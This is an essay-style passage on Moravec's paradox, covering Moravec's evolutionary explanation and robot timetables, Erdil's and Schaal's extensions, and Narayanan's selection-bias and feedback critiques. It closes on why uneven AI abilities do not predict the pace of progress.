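Hans Moravec, another roboticist, tried to use nature to predict which abilities machines would gain first. In a passage of *Mind Children* (1988) quoted in *On logic and generative AI* (2024), he observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox, and often shorten it to "what is hard for us is easy for AI, and the other way round".

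In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traces the idea to the early 1970s, when researchers connected cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

His explanation has three steps:

1. Our ancestors' survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made large parts of the brain extremely good at both.
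2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are still bad at it.
3. We don't notice either fact, because everybody can see and walk, and until recently nothing reasoned better than we did.

Arithmetic is Moravec's best example of the second step. William Shanks spent years calculating π by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

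Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argued that an old ability is hard to automate only if it was also valuable enough for natural selection to keep improving it. Communication, for example, is old, but computers send each other information far faster than we do. He added that the abilities selection kept improving look easy because people hardly differ in them. Metabolic efficiency, for instance, varies far less between people than mathematical productivity, which may well differ tenfold. He therefore expected AI to automate mathematics, research, programming and writing novels before car repair, plumbing or surgery.

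### Robots in the home

Moravec also set dates, by matching the computing power of future robots to the brains of animals.

| Period | Comparable animal | What household and factory robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | Climb stairs, clean bathrooms, cook meals, by following fixed programs |
| 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learn from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearse a task in a simulated world before doing it |
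| 2030–2040 | Human | Reason about what they perceive |

The comparison with animals supplied the timetable, which was wrong for the home. By 2010, the robot most households could buy was one that vacuumed the floor. In January 2026, Narayanan, whose criticism comes below, was still asking whether robots would finally fold our clothes and load our dishwashers. That June, a comic strip reproduced in Language Log's *More on Moravec's Paradox* (2026) included a joke about "inept AI laundry-folding videos". The joke is weak evidence, but it relies on readers having seen such videos.

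Computing power wasn't what held the robots back, since the hardware arrived roughly on schedule and the housekeeping robot did not. Moravec thought the first generation would need a billion calculations per second, and ordinary personal computers reached about that speed around 2000. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected hardware to match the brain in the 2020s. Erdil estimates that one leading AI chip at the time he wrote already had about the raw processing power of a brain. This is a reason to be cautious about dating human-level AI by the size of a network, as Kokotajlo's Shorty does. Moravec also expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that saw and moved, but it came from networks trained on text.

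He was more accurate on two other points. Roboticists now train many robots in simulation first, much as he described. He also expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years, and AI programs proved the theorems five years early.

### What fits the paradox and what doesn't

The contrast between the Riemann hypothesis and the laundry illustrates the paradox very well. Erdil's order has also held up fairly well over two years, although mathematics and programming were already improving fast when he wrote.

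Other cases fit less well. Vision is as old as movement, but computers became good at recognising objects around 2012, long before they were good at research mathematics. In 1997, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that machines would flood from the bottom up, a metaphor reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*. He put theorem-proving in the foothills and social interaction among the highest peaks, beside hand-eye coordination. But Prunty and colleagues found that social understanding was one of the strongest abilities of the AI systems they studied, at least on written tests. Flight is also an ancient skill, but the Wright brothers managed a simple version of it decades before a computer played chess.

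A supporter of the paradox could answer that naming objects is only part of seeing, and that planes still can't land on a twig as birds do. That may be right. But if the old skill is always defined as whichever part machines still can't do, then a skill's evolutionary age no longer predicts how hard it will be for machines.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a more basic criticism in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He found that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then look at the correlation. AI researchers mostly discuss two kinds of task. Some are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, and researchers like these because they know a solution exists. Others are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, and these make money.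 Researchers rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as telling how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

Leaving tasks out can create the paradox from nothing. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 of each kind.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 (researchers discuss 10) | 100 (researchers discuss 100) |
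| Hard for people | 100 (researchers discuss 100) | 100 (researchers discuss 10) |

The correlation between human difficulty and AI difficulty is zero across all 400 tasks, but −0.82 across the 220 that researchers discuss. No one has counted the real tasks, and it isn't obvious how anyone would, since listing "all tasks" requires the same sort of arbitrary choices as a universal intelligence score.

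Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, assumes that Moravec's paradox is true and works out what it implies about jobs. He had an AI model score 19,000 work tasks on features such as how much people differ in their ability to do them and how much data exists. Management and science came out as the most exposed to automation, and construction and maintenance among the least. Schaal didn't measure whether AI could do the tasks, so the index doesn't test the paradox.

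Narayanan suggests that AI progress depends mainly on whether a system can get fast and accurate feedback, as it can in chess but not in legal argument. This is close to the checkable-rewards explanation of jaggedness. In January 2026 he still considered scientific research an unsolved problem, and he doubts that AI reasoning will become superhuman. AI's results in mathematics over the following months count somewhat against that doubt, but they fit his explanation well, because models can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct.

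The evolution and feedback explanations make the same prediction about mathematics, a recent human skill with answers that a computer can check. Their predictions differ for old skills with good feedback and recent skills with poor feedback. AI learned early to recognise objects in labelled photographs, an old skill with good feedback. Mollick found that the best model of November 2026 was bad at knowing when to stop revising a research paper, a recent skill with poor feedback. Both cases favour the feedback explanation, but two cases are too few to test it.

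The paradox can also give false comfort. People who expect physical work to stay hard for AI may put off preparing for robots, but Narayanan points out that self-driving cars are already on the roads and are much safer than human drivers.

### Why unevenness doesn't predict the pace

AI's abilities were uneven throughout this period. In 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic but played chess badly. Dreyfus complained that in nine years chess programs had only gone from playing poorly on a reduced board to playing poorly on a full one. In 2026 models could prove the Riemann hypothesis but could not reliably do laundry, and their best score on FrontierMath's hardest problems had risen by more than 90 points in the 14 months to September. The claim that such unevenness is normal was equally true when progress had stalled and when it was rapid.

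The claim that an AI system's abilities are uneven is no basis for predicting progress, because it describes differences between abilities at one time, while progress is a change in abilities over time. Suppose a system scores 60 at mathematics and 10 at housework. If its successor gets the same scores, there has been no progress. If the successor scores 95 and 45, it is better at both and may put many people out of work. The gap is 50 points in both cases, so neither someone who says "of course it's uneven, everything is" nor a critic who points to the housework score has given a reason to expect one successor over the other.

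### How people came to remember these cases

These cases can't show how often comparisons with nature mislead forecasters, because they are not a random sample. People remember Simon because he was famous and badly wrong, and Dreyfus because he was rude. Someone who compared computers with animals in 1970 and made an unremarkable, roughly correct forecast would be mostly forgotten. Narayanan's complaint about tasks also applies to predictions, since people keep retelling the surprising ones.

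Dreyfus writes that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a fellow critic, also liked to collect failed predictions. One was Edwin Reifler's 1957 forecast that he would have a machine within about two years that could read a whole printed page at a glance. Bar-Hillel himself passed on a more cautious estimate of five years for a reliable print reader, which also proved wrong. A fair count would include every forecast published in some period, even the dull ones, and score each without knowing who made it.
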